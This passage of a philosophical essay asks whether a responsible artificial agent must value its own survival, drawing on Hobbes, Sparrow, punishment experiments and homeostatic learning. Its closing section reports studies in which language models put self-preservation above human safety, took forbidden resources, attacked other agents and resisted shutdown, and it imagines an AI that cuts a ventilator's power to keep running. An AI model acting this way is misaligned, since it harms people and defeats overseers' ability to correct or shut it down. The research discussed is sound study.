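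Hobbes also thinks that self-preservation limits what people can promise. A man can validly agree that others may kill him if he breaks his promise, but he cannot validly agree not to resist when they try. People give up rights to make their lives more secure, so Hobbes thinks it makes no sense to interpret anyone's words as giving up the right to defend their life. He points out that armed guards take criminals to their execution, even though the criminals have consented to the law that condemns them.

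A robot without self-concern would have no wish to defend itself, so it could sincerely promise not to, which Hobbes thinks no human can do. It would be harder to frighten into keeping its other promises. But Hobbes relied on fear because a better motive, caring about keeping one's word, is rare among humans, and it need not be rare among machines. If engineers could build a robot with that motive, its partners could rely on it instead of fear.

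In chapter IX of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart lists some plain facts about people that explain why their societies need certain rules. One is that people can easily injure and kill each other, which is a reason to have rules against violence. Hart imagines creatures with shells so hard that they could hardly hurt each other, and who would therefore lack an obvious reason for a rule against killing. He also observes that people are roughly equal in power, since even the strongest must sleep, and that this gives everyone a reason to restrain themselves if others do the same.

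Hart's point about injury concerns possible victims. If an armoured robot works in a railway yard alongside soft-bodied workers, they have an excellent reason to want a rule against violence that covers it. The robot lacks only the usual selfish reason to accept the rule, because it doesn't need the workers to refrain from attacking it. Hart thought that sanctions mainly protect people who would obey the law voluntarily from those who would not, and that fear of sanctions is not normally why people obey. A robot that kept the rule for the workers' sake would be obeying voluntarily.

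### What a sanction has to take away

A small calculation makes Hobbes's condition on punishment more exact. The numbers are only illustrative. Let G be what an agent would gain by breaking its word, p the chance that a sanction follows, and L what the agent would lose through the sanction by its own lights. If the agent has no other reason to keep its word, it will keep it only when

G < p × L

Suppose an agent would gain 10 by breaking a promise and the chance of a sanction is 0.5. The loss from the sanction, L, then has to be more than 20 for the agent to keep the promise.

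| Agent | L | p × L | Keeps its word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who dreads prison | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| A robot that minds nothing a court could do | 0 | 0 | No |
| A robot that values its survival but has a recent backup | 5 | 2.5 | No |
| A robot that values only a project, which a court could end | 100 | 50 | Yes |

A robot might spend ten years restoring a viaduct and be content for another robot to finish the work. Threatening to switch it off would not deter it, but threatening to demolish the viaduct would, and having a copy of its software would not undo that loss. The argument from sanctions therefore requires an agent to value something that others can take away, which need not be its own survival.

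Demolishing a viaduct would also punish everyone who used it, so a court would do better to threaten the robot's budget for stone. Courts already deal with companies this way. A company doesn't fear death, but it can sign contracts because it and its owners have money to lose.

Money also protects the other party in a way that fear does not, because the usual remedy for a broken contract is compensation, which makes up for the loss whether or not the payer minds paying. A customer might be safer with an indifferent robot with plenty of money than with a terrified robot with none. Dennett's examples, imprisonment and dismantling, are closer to criminal penalties, and they make the contract problem look more dependent on fear than it is. Still, he was asking for a robot that deserved the standing of a responsible agent, and having money would not make a robot deserve that standing.

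Copying can reduce p as well as L. If a robot ran in many bodies at once, the police might seize the body that broke the promise while another kept the proceeds.

People also keep promises for reasons that the calculation leaves out. A woman might promise her dying brother, with nobody else in the room, that she will look after his dog. Once he is dead, no one will know if she gives the dog away. He can still reasonably trust her, and she will wrong him if she breaks her word, although she has nothing to fear. A swindler's promise still binds him, even though nobody should believe it. Dennett's argument is about whether a promise is credible, so it does not show that an invulnerable agent would be free to break its promises.

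Without sanctions, people would need other grounds for trusting a robot, such as its past conduct or an inspection of its program. Inspection may not help much, since Dennett warns that nobody can in practice understand the inner workings of some AI systems. He preferred to keep machines as tools and hold humans accountable for them. His proposals include licensing the operators of powerful systems, much like pharmacists and crane operators, and requiring them to be bonded. The operator forfeits the bond money if things go wrong, so somebody has something to lose.

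### Whether responsibility requires the possibility of punishment

Sanctions deter wrongdoing, but people also impose them because they think wrongdoers deserve them. A sanction can serve one of these purposes without the other. Jailing an innocent man would deter thieves if everyone believed he was guilty, but he would not deserve it. A murderer with a week to live may deserve a sentence that would deter nobody. The calculation above is only about deterrence, so a robot that no threat could influence might still deserve blame.

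Backups also make it harder to decide who deserves punishment. If Dennett's diver had robbed a bank on Saturday before he jumped, the man who woke up on Sunday would have been restored from a copy made before the robbery. He would not remember it, and if the diver had first thought of it on Saturday, the restored man would never have intended it. It is not obvious that he would deserve prison, though he would have the character of someone who robs banks.

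Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a machine which nobody could punish would not be responsible at all. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow thinks that the more autonomous such a machine is, the less its programmers and commanders control what it does, and the less fair it is to blame them. That leaves the machine, and he argues against blaming it as follows:

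1. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of blame or praise, and consequently of punishment or reward.
2. An agent can be a fitting target of punishment only if one can at least conceive of punishing it.
3. Nothing counts as punishing an agent unless the agent suffers as a result.
4. For the foreseeable future, machines will not be able to suffer in the relevant way.

Sparrow considers whether people could punish a robot by docking its wages, restraining it, sending shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it. These measures might satisfy a desire for revenge, but he says they would be punishment only if the robot's suffering made the same sort of moral claim on people as human suffering does. Friction in unoiled gears would not make that claim. If the robot turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it.

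Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own choices in battle, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children do not understand what they are doing well enough to deserve punishment. When they kill civilians, perhaps nobody is fully responsible. Sparrow expects machines to reach this intermediate state and finds it hard to imagine them leaving it. He concludes that using them in war would be unfair either to the people they killed or to the officers who took the blame.

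None of the four steps in Sparrow's argument mentions survival. The robot that felt pain in its crushed foot but did not mind being switched off for good could meet his condition. Destroying it would be a poor punishment, but so is the death penalty for a man who wants to die, and a court can imprison him instead. Sparrow's argument, like Véliz's, therefore supports requiring a capacity to suffer, but not a desire to go on existing.

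Sparrow's view is also open to doubt. People blame each other for many things that nobody would punish, such as forgetting a daughter's birthday. Sparrow could answer that the forgetful father can at least suffer, and that being blamed is itself unpleasant. A better test is someone who cannot suffer. Suppose a gangster takes a pill that permanently removes his capacity for suffering and then spends ten years robbing people. If responsibility required the possibility of punishment at the time of the crime, the pill would make him blameless for the robberies. He might still be responsible for taking the pill, but most people would blame him for the robberies as well.

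Sparrow could reply that the gangster could once suffer, whereas a robot may never have been able to. But then he could no longer argue from the fact that trying to punish the robot is pointless, because punishing the gangster would be equally pointless.

### Blame without suffering

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023) argues that a robot could deserve blame without being able to suffer. It considers future military robots that can recognise moral considerations in their own field of work and respond to criticism. To correct their mistakes, these robots would need what the paper calls machine guilt, a state that represents an act as wrong, represents how wrong it was, and causes the robot to revise how it judges similar acts. This state would serve some of the functions of human guilt without being unpleasant.

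On this account, someone deserves blame when the functions of blame are appropriately directed at them. One function is to mark an act as wrong, and another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot that bombed surrendering soldiers could have done wrong, and it could admit this and explain how it was changing its judgements, so it would be a fitting target of blame.

The paper concedes that nothing can strictly be punishment if it does no harm. It proposes the term "punishment*" for treatment such as disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. People justify human punishment by saying that it deters crime, restores trust, expresses condemnation or teaches people what not to do. The paper argues that if these justifications are good, they can also justify punishment*. A robot could improve morally without the pain of guilt, which humans may need. Anyone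 who objected that the robot had not been hurt would then have to explain why hurting it mattered, and the paper gives little weight to a mere desire to see wrongdoers in pain.

Many retributivists, who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, would reply that their view is about justice, not enjoying pain. They could accept everything the paper says about deterrence and teaching and still deny that the robot had received what it deserved. The paper's account of blame also risks applying to too many things. A spam filter adjusts itself when a user marks a message as junk, but it does not deserve blame for letting the message through. Unlike the filter, the robot recognises moral considerations and can acknowledge a wrong. Whether those differences are enough depends on whether it understands what it is acknowledging, and the error-correcting state does not guarantee that it does.

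The paper ends by asking why engineers should not build robots that revise their judgements as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong. It accepts that engineers might do so, and that nobody would then need to punish the robots. On the paper's account, such robots could still be to blame even though they would have nothing to fear from a court.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens look for a human to take responsibility instead. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every act in a military conflict, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. This would give the families of the dead soldiers someone to hold to account, who could have a great deal to lose. But even if a general had agreed to answer for the aircraft, the decision to bomb the column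 would not have been the general's. The families could demand an apology or compensation from the general and still wonder whether the machine was to blame.

### Building machines that can suffer

Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, comes closer than Sparrow to making self-concern a condition of responsibility. He says that responsible agents can feel, are vulnerable, and know they have something to lose by being injured or ceasing to exist. He lists these capacities alongside values, empathy and plans, and gives no separate argument for including that knowledge. A person can also know what they have to lose without caring about losing it, like the widow who could picture her next ten years and wanted none of them.

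Zárdai uses this account to argue that no one should build autonomous agents to fight wars. If the machines lacked the capacities of responsible agents, they would be unfit to decide whom to kill. If they had those capacities, they could suffer and be afraid, and it would be cruel to create them only to send them into battle. He compares this to creating slaves doomed to miserable lives. Sparrow similarly argues that although armies want robots so that they can fight without risking their soldiers' lives, the deaths of robots that could really suffer would matter as much as the deaths of soldiers.

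Whoever designed such a machine's desires would face the same objection outside war. Dennett's artificial wanderlust would give a robot a longing so that courts could threaten to frustrate it. A built-in terror of death would be worse. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* tries to avoid the problem by leaving out the mechanisms that produce pain.

The charge of cruelty is a good reason not to build a robot that can suffer, but it does not show that the robot would be blameless if someone built it anyway. Parents who had a son only because they wanted an unpaid farmhand would have treated him badly, but he could still grow up to be responsible for what he did.

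### Experiments on the wish to punish machines

People may want to punish a machine whether or not it can suffer. The philosopher John Danaher predicted that as machines cause more harm, people will look for a culprit who deserves punishment and fail to find one. He calls this a retribution gap. People might then punish a programmer or manufacturer who does not deserve it.

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,315 US residents online and assigned each a story about harm in medicine or war. The agent in the story was an AI program, a robot or a human, and it acted either under supervision or on its own. Participants rated how responsible the agent was and how much punishment it deserved, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. The machines averaged 1.48 for responsibility and 1.42 for punishment, compared with 2.34 and 2.41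 for the humans. Participants thought the machines were only slightly aware of what they were doing, with an average rating of 0.54.

The participants who read about machines also rated what punishment would achieve, on a five-point scale centered on 0. On average, they wanted to punish machines to some extent but doubted that punishment would deter a machine (−0.75) or satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89). Those with more faith in deterrence wanted more punishment, but the correlation was modest (0.34). On average, participants also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96). Denying machines assets would remove the easiest way to enforce a contract with one.

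On average, these participants thought that machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55), but those who believed more strongly that machines could reform were no keener to punish them. The data therefore do not support the explanation that by "punishing" a program participants meant correcting it.

Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, studied how a robot's apparent emotions affect these judgements. A small humanoid robot told participants about a runaway train carrying four miners. The robot could have diverted the train onto a side track, where the train would have killed one other miner, but it did nothing and the four died. The robot told the story flatly to half of the participants. With the rest, it looked down, its eyes glowed blue, and it said it felt guilty and ashamed. The researchers ran the experiment online with 108 American and 106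 Dutch participants, and then in a laboratory in Eindhoven with another 106.

Both the American participants and the Dutch participants online gave the robot higher average ratings for blame than for punishment, although the paper's title suggests that people wanted to punish it more than they wanted to blame it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Americans gave the robot 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment over the deaths, and the Dutch gave it 2.59 and 2.18. All four averages are below the middle of the scale. The title reflects a different result from the online studies, in which a statistical model based on how much the robot seemed able to think and feel helped to predict punishment but not blame. In the laboratory, the model predicted neither.

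Lee and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to punish a robot that seems unable to feel. In an exploratory analysis of the American data, however, people who attributed more feeling to the robot wanted to punish it more. Among the Dutch online participants, the effect of apparent feeling depended on how capable of thought the robot seemed. Lee and colleagues describe the results across the studies as inconsistent, and suggest that people who had met the experimenters may have been less willing to punish the experimenters' robot.

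People sometimes hold a robot accountable when they deal with it in person. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Participants had to find seven objects, and the game was set up so that they would all find more, but Robovie insisted they had found only five. Many of them argued with it. Afterwards, 65% said the robot was at least partly accountable, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. Experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, though most participants believed it was acting on its own.

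Researchers still have much to learn about why people want to punish machines, as the subtitle of *Till I can get my satisfaction: Open Questions in the Public Desire to Punish AI* (2025) indicates. Lima and colleagues varied how autonomous the agent was, and Lee and colleagues varied how emotional the robot seemed, but neither varied whether the machine minded being destroyed. A direct test would describe two robots that did the same wrong for the same reasons, only one of which wanted to survive, and ask people how much blame each deserved.

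## Machines built to have needs, and machines that act to keep running

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that a robot could want to survive, or care about anything else, only if it had a body that has to keep itself going. On this view, seeds matter to a sparrow because it would die within days without food, but nothing matters to a laptop, which can lie in a drawer for years and still work when plugged in.

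If this view is right and all caring comes from a body's effort to survive, nobody could build the viaduct robot, which was supposed to care about its viaduct without caring about itself. A machine with no stake in its own survival could not care about five workers on a track either.

### The organic view

The philosopher Steve Torrance set out an early version of what he later called the organic view in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics* (2005), and revised it in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* (2008). The argument runs roughly as follows:

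1. A living thing continually remakes itself. It exchanges material with its surroundings and maintains a boundary between itself and them. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-making.
2. Because it keeps itself in existence, a living thing has purposes of its own. A machine has only the purposes that its makers and users give it.
3. Only living things can feel.
4. Only beings that can feel are moral patients.
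5. Only moral patients can be full moral agents, because moral reasoning requires an agent to identify with what others feel.

Torrance does not fully commit to this view and says it may be wrong. The view excludes machines that run on ordinary computers, however clever they are, but an organism that chemists made from scratch could count if it maintained itself as a sparrow does.

Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, objects that plants and single-celled organisms also maintain themselves, though few people think they feel anything. This shows that self-maintenance is not enough for feeling, but the organic view says only that feeling requires it. Tollon's more damaging objection is that Torrance gives no good reason why feeling could not arise in a programmed machine, and simply assumes that a system that keeps itself going has a point of view. The neuroscientist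 Anil Seth also thinks the living body matters to consciousness. According to Ball, in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn’t conscious*, Seth holds that living systems have "skin in the game" because they actively maintain themselves. Ball presents this as a reason for caution about conscious machines, but it does not rule them out.

Even if every step of the organic view is correct, it does not make self-concern a condition of moral agency, because it requires a self-maintaining body, and an agent can have one without valuing its own survival. The depressed driver does not care whether she wakes up tomorrow, but her body still heals cuts, fights infections and keeps its temperature near 37 degrees. She therefore meets the organic view's condition as fully as someone who loves life. A bacterium also meets it, by swimming towards food.

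### Whether a moral agent must be a moral patient

The last premise of the organic view is that a moral agent must also be a moral patient. Torrance recognises that some cases challenge this premise. In one, the owners of a ski resort let a computer system decide each day whether a slope is safe to open. If the system opened a dangerous slope, people might hold it accountable in a way they would never hold a faulty cable car, even though neither has any interests. In another, a program that shops for a client steals a stranger's bank details to pay for something.

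Neither case refutes the premise. Torrance describes the ski system as following its rules without comprehending them, so one could say it is accountable only in the loose sense in which a thermometer is reliable. A counterexample would need a machine that is more clearly a moral agent.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, start with a toaster that turns on a warning light when it gets too hot. An ordinary toaster does this because its designers wanted to prevent burns, while a more advanced one would do it because it had worked out that it ought to warn people. Even the advanced toaster would be too simple to be much of a moral agent, but a system that could weigh competing moral principles across many unfamiliar situations might be a limited one. Formosa and colleagues suggest that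 if such a system was not conscious, nobody could wrong it, because it would have no interests that it could experience as satisfied or frustrated.

They do not claim such a machine is possible, and they accept that anyone who thinks moral deliberation requires consciousness will reject the example. The example therefore shows what would follow if consciousness were unnecessary for moral agency, which is the point in dispute. They also think current systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, because these systems pursue objectives that somebody else set.

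Every moral agent that people have met so far can also be wronged, but this doesn't show that moral agents must be moral patients. Those agents also share features that moral agency doesn't require, such as having a liver. Torrance's own reason for the premise is that moral reasoning requires empathy, and empathy requires feeling. Beings that can feel can suffer, and Torrance's *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics* (2014) ties being a patient closely to the ability to experience satisfaction or suffering. On this account, agents are patients because they can feel, and being a patient is not a separate requirement. This defence of the premise therefore rests on the same claim as Véliz's argument, that moral understanding requires sentience.

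There may be another reason to accept that all moral agents are moral patients. Suppose the robot at the switch is trying to protect the workers, and a saboteur feeds it false pictures so that it sends the trolley into them. The saboteur has wronged the workers. He may also have wronged the robot, by turning its attempt to do right into a killing. If he has, then anything that can try to do right can be wronged, and all moral agents are patients. But the robot would be a patient because it was an agent, whether or not it minded being destroyed. The premise could therefore be true without supporting the claim that a responsible agent must value its own survival.

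### Haugeland and Boden on machines that do not care

In his essay *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, explains that he was thinking of a sense of self that experience can diminish or enlarge. People need to know what guilt, shame and embarrassment are like to understand much of what others say. For example, a man might tell his friends that he gave a warm speech about the bride and then noticed that he was at the wrong wedding. Haugeland thought a translator has to see why this is embarrassing in order to translate the story well.

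Language models now translate such stories competently. Defenders of Haugeland can reply that the models do not understand what they translate. *Haugeland’s understanding* (2025) applies his essay to these models and argues that understanding requires both care and the capacity to take responsibility. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) draws on Martin Heidegger's notion of care to argue that a system without care cannot challenge its goals or ask whether it ought to be optimising anything.

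If this is right, a machine that cared about nothing could not be responsible. But the self that Haugeland had in mind is different from the body that the organic view starts with. The guest at the wrong wedding was embarrassed but never in danger, and somebody with no wish to live another year could be just as embarrassed. Haugeland's complaint therefore supports requiring an agent to care about what it is and does, but not requiring it to care how long it lasts. A writer in Epoché Magazine (2023), who accepts much of the complaint, thinks that engineers might eventually make computers give a damn.

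Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, came closer to making survival the source of caring. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, she argued that human caring is based on needs, which most people share. Goals vary, but people accept them only in relation to their needs. Computers have no needs, she argued, so they cannot care. An article by the Michael Dukakis Institute, *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, summarises her contrast between living creatures, which need food, warmth and sleep, and machines, whose goals come from humans. A chess program has the goal of winning, but in Boden's view it would make no difference to the program if it lost every game.

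Boden used this argument against Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves. *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) quotes her as saying that Omohundro "begs the question" by assuming that a machine can care about its own preservation as people do. She is right that the prediction does not show that machines care, but it does not need to, because a machine could protect itself effectively without caring.

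Boden's argument also has a gap, because having needs is not enough for caring. A rose bush needs water but cares about nothing, and a man under anaesthetic needs oxygen but does not care about it at the time. Boden's own example illustrates this for caring about others. *Robot says* compares AI systems with John Marcher, the hero of Henry James's *The Beast in the Jungle*, who is considerate to his friend May for years although she never really matters to him. Marcher has as many bodily needs as any other man, and they have not led him to care about her.

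It is harder to tell whether needs are necessary for caring. *meh bots* (2018), a critical commentary on Boden's lecture, objects that she does not explain why human motives are special or why machines could never have them. Boden seems to rely largely on people's social nature, and the commentary questions whether a child who grew up alone would have no more motives than a computer. It suggests that human motives are distinctive because people can imagine a possible future, like or detest it, and plan accordingly. If that is right, an agent could form a motive that had nothing to do with its bodily needs. For example, a retired teacher might spend her evenings trying to prove a theorem that will never feed or warm her. Boden could answer that the teacher needs a sense of achievement, but if every motive counts as evidence of a need, we can't use the claim that motives require needs to determine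 which machines could have motives.

Harvey (2024) argues that engineers have mostly built AI systems as tools with no motivations of their own, so people can blame any harm on the human users, since "the robots could not care less". This may be true of tools, but it does not settle who is to blame when a machine that engineers have deliberately built to have needs causes harm.

### Man and Damasio's feeling machines

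In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose how to build one. They rely on homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions, such as temperature or energy, within the range a system needs in order to go on existing. Science News, in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, describes the main parts of their proposal:

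1. **Vulnerable materials.** Engineers make the robot from soft materials that the world can easily damage. A steel robot has no reason to notice a paper cut.
2. **Internal sensing.** Sensors in those materials tell the robot about its own condition, such as a tear in its skin.
3. **A regulated range.** The robot has to keep its internal conditions within limits, as an animal keeps its body temperature within limits.
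4. **Signals of threat.** When a condition moves towards a limit, the robot registers that something is wrong, and this guides what it does next. These signals are what Man and Damasio call an artificial equivalent of feeling.

The robot would also learn to connect events around it with changes inside it. After a few cuts, it might associate the sight of broken glass with damage to its skin and start to avoid glass without being programmed to. Man and Damasio hope that such a robot would discover its basic goals for itself. They also think that advanced human thought grew out of the problem of staying alive, and that a robot concerned with its survival might become more intelligent in general.

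If their plan worked, the robot would have something like needs, which would answer part of Boden's objection. But the designers would still have chosen the soft skin, the sensors and the limits. People could therefore dispute whether the robot's needs were its own, just as they could dispute whether its other goals were.

### The drive formula

Researchers can express this kind of regulation mathematically. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it a high total of a number called reward. Each internal condition has a set point, which is its ideal value. The drive, D, is the distance between the present internal state and the set points, and the reward for an action is the amount by which D falls:

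reward = D before − D after

Suppose a robot's only internal condition is its battery charge, with a set point of 100. At a charge of 40, D is 60. If the robot charges to 60, D falls to 40 and the reward is 20. If it then works until the charge is back at 40, D returns to 60 and the reward is −20.

With two conditions, D can be the straight-line distance from the set points. Suppose the battery is 40 units below its set point and the motor is 30 units above its own. Then D is √(40² + 30²) = 50. If charging brings the battery to 30 units below its set point but heats the motor to 40 units above its own, D is still 50, so the robot gets no reward for charging. It may do better to let its motor cool first.

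A robot that followed this formula would act to preserve itself, perhaps in ways that surprised its makers. It is harder to say whether this would be self-concern, because keeping its battery full is not a means to any other goal the robot has. Unlike the delivery robot, it would go on charging even if its owners offered a replacement that would do all of its work.

However, the formula gives no value to existence itself. If a robot adds up its rewards without discounting later ones, the total is D at the start minus D at the end, because the rises and falls in between cancel out. A fully charged robot starts with D at 0, so it cannot gain anything from another day of operation, whereas a person in perfect health usually wants to go on living.

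Now suppose the robot has a charge of 60 and a failing battery that will never hold more than 50 again. If it carries on, D will rise from 40 to at least 50, and its total reward will be −10 or worse. If someone switches it off now and the calculation stops there, its total is 0, so it scores higher if it is switched off. A designer could change this by treating a switched-off robot as having a charge of 0. Switching it off would then raise D from 40 to 100, for a reward of −60, and the robot would do better to carry on at a charge of 50. Whether the robot avoids being switched off therefore depends on how the designer counts the final state.

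Even if that choice favours survival, it is unclear whether the robot values anything. A thermostat set to 20 degrees also acts to reduce the distance from a set point, and nobody thinks it wants the room to be warm. A reader who commented on *meh bots* suggested that a system cares about its goals only if it can compare them with each other. By that standard, a digger wasp does not care about its young, because each time an experimenter moves its prey a few inches from the nest, it drags the prey back and goes in to inspect the nest again. A robot that could give up some charge to finish an important job would pass this test. On Semler's account of desire, that robot might want a full battery, but on Véliz's account of valuing, it could not value one unless it could feel. The formula is compatible with either answer.

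### From vulnerability to empathy

Caring about its own battery would not make a robot care about anyone else. Man and Damasio recognize this and propose two rules for their robots, "feel good" and "feel empathy". They expect a robot with genuine feelings to behave well if its feelings are always linked to the feelings of others. The second rule matters more for moral behavior, because a robot that followed only the first might push a worker out of the way to reach a charger.

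Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, develop the idea in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They argue that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise people's feelings or display suitable responses, but leaves out feeling itself. A machine with only these skills could resemble a sociopath, who may recognise that someone is frightened without being moved by it. They conclude that AI must be artificially vulnerable and fully empathic to protect human welfare. The paper proposes this requirement but does not demonstrate that vulnerable machines treat people better.

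Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested a simple version of the idea in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), using simulated agents that learned to keep their own internal states in good condition. In one arrangement, an agent could observe its partner's internal state, which Yoshida and Man compare to cognitive empathy. In another, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own, which they compare to affective empathy. Across three simple environments, agents learned to help only when their partner's state affected their own. Yoshida and Man continued this work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

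A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the link matters. Suppose one agent can pass food to another. Passing it raises the giver's own drive by 10 and lowers the partner's by 20. If the giver's reward depends only on its own drive, passing the food earns it −10. Now let the giver's drive also include the partner's drive multiplied by a weight, w. The reward for passing the food becomes

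20w − 10

so giving pays only if w is more than 0.5. An agent that can observe the partner's drive perfectly but has a w of 0 will keep the food.

The agents' own needs therefore did not produce helping by themselves. The giver's own need is the only thing in the formula that counts against passing the food. If an engineer removed it and left only the partner's drive, the giver would pass the food whenever w was above 0. The simulations show that an agent which has learned to look after itself will help when another agent's need counts as its own, but they do not show that an agent must be vulnerable to help.

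In these simulations, the partner's distress could not trouble the agent if the agent had no troubles of its own, and someone might defend vulnerability on that ground. But an agent that helps only to relieve its own distress may not be a good model of moral concern. A woman who gives money to a beggar because the sight of him upsets her could get the same relief by crossing the road. Similarly, if a simulated agent could cut the link with its partner, it could relieve its distress without feeding anyone. People usually think that a moral agent should want the other person to be all right, rather than want to stop noticing that he is not.

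### Self-preservation as a test for moral consideration

A 2023 paper in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* treats self-preservation as necessary and sufficient for moral consideration, so a robot would have a moral claim on people if and only if it preserves itself. This criterion is easier to apply than sentience, because observers can see what a robot does to protect itself but not what it feels. Tollon makes a related complaint about the organic view, that people judge sentience by whether a creature looks like them. Fish get little sympathy because they have no facial expressions that people recognise, though some fish use tools and cooperate.

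If self-preservation means only self-preserving behaviour, the criterion is too broad, because even a robot vacuum cleaner meets it. Fisher sees no panic in his own vacuum cleaner (*Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*), and few people would think he owed it anything. Requiring a being to value its own survival would wrongly exclude Kant's unhappy man, who no longer wants to live but whom it would plainly be wrong to torture. A defender could reply that the man still belongs to a kind of being that normally wants to live, but that reply would not cover a robot that could suffer and had never wanted to survive.

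This is a test for moral patients, so it does not settle which beings are moral agents. A cat could pass it without being to blame for anything. Unless all moral agents must also be moral patients, a robot that failed it could still be a moral agent.

### Language models and their own continuation

Man and Damasio's robot would have a body to maintain, whereas present language models have no comparable body, and a developer can run many copies of the same model at once. Researchers have nonetheless begun to study how these models choose in scenarios where their own continuation conflicts with human welfare.

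Manuel Herrador (2025) created one such test, *The PacifAIst Benchmark*. Some of its 700 scenarios set the model's own preservation against human safety, others involve conflicts over resources, and the rest test whether the model will protect its goals by evading human control. Herrador scored eight models on how often they chose the option that put humans first. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 90.31%, and GPT-5 lowest, at 79.49%. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4, did notably worse in the self-preservation scenarios than in the others. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest.

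GPT-5's overall score of 79.49% combines three kinds of conflict, only one of which is directly about survival, so it does not mean that the model valued its own existence about a fifth of the time. The scenarios are also hypothetical, and a model loses nothing by choosing self-sacrifice in a test. People's predictions of what they would do in a burning building have a similar limitation.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), by Alireza Mohamadi and Ali Yavari, gives models a series of choices in a simulated survival scenario where several agents need resources to keep going. The agents can take permitted resources, cooperate, or draw on a resource that humans critically need and the rules forbid them to touch. Of the 11 models, some consistently respected the rule, some exploited the forbidden resource, and others changed their behaviour with the circumstances. Many broke the rule more often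 when resources were scarce. Mohamadi and Yavari then added a system that represented guilt and satisfaction and fed them back into the models' decisions. Violations fell significantly and cooperation increased. This system, like the machine guilt proposed for military robots, could change how an agent behaved, but that would not show that the agent felt guilty.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed models in a simulated world where agents use up energy and die when it reaches zero. They did not tell the agents to value survival. Agents shared food when it was plentiful, but under extreme scarcity the strongest models attacked other agents at rates of over 80%. In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure, and compliance dropped from 100% to 33% when they had to cross a lethal poison zone to reach it.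 The victims of the attacks were other simulated agents, so the study provides little evidence about how models weigh human lives. Some language models have also resisted their own shutdown in safety tests.

Such behaviour has at least two explanations that do not involve self-concern. One is that the agent must survive to reach its goal, since it cannot bring back any treasure if it dies in the poison zone. A researcher could test this by telling the agent that a replacement will certainly finish the task. If the agent then walks into the poison, it was probably protecting itself for the sake of the treasure.

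If the model still refuses, it may be imitating text. Developers train language models to continue human writing, in which people flee from danger and fictional computers beg their crews not to turn them off. A model may therefore act to preserve itself when a scenario resembles a survival story. Masumori and Ikegami themselves suggest that this training embeds survival-oriented habits in the models. An actor playing a drowning man also shouts for help, though the actor has a life offstage, and it is uncertain what, if anything, a model wants apart from the roles it plays. Imitation does not exclude self-concern, since children learn many of their values by copying, but the behaviour alone cannot establish that a model values its own survival.

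Developers also try to shape how models regard their own continuation, which makes the behaviour still harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its guidelines for model behaviour, prohibits models from pursuing self-preservation or the avoidance of shutdown as ends in themselves. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine humans' ability to correct it or shut it down, and encourages it to think afresh about memory and continuity without assuming that its situation mirrors a human's. Anthropic had also committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Retiring a model would then be less final than death, for much the same reason that backups made Dennett's robot hard to threaten.

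These documents state what developers want, but a model may not behave as they describe. If a model calmly accepts shutdown, it may have no self-concern, or it may have learned that this is the approved answer. A plea to keep running is just as ambiguous.

Fisher suggests that engineers could give machines a sensible form of self-protection that does not depend on fear. His reasons are partly economic, since a careless robot would waste an expensive investment. In his proposal, an AI agent chooses actions by weighing their effects on the health of the humans involved, on those humans' wider well-being, and on its own mind. Its body counts for much less, since engineers can replace it. The agent could take some risks with its body to save a person, and would normally not sacrifice a human life to protect its mind. How strongly it protected itself would depend on how much weight engineers gave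 to the effect on its mind.

Raising that weight would make the agent more cautious about its own survival, but it would not improve the agent's understanding of what a death means to the dead person's family, or its ability to act on that understanding. Suppose a hospital's AI system cuts the power to a patient's ventilator to keep its own servers running. A desire to survive would explain the act, much as greed explains a theft. To decide whether the system was to blame, people would have to find out whether it understood what the ventilator was for and could have acted on that understanding. They would have to ask the same questions if it had cut the power to save the hospital money.

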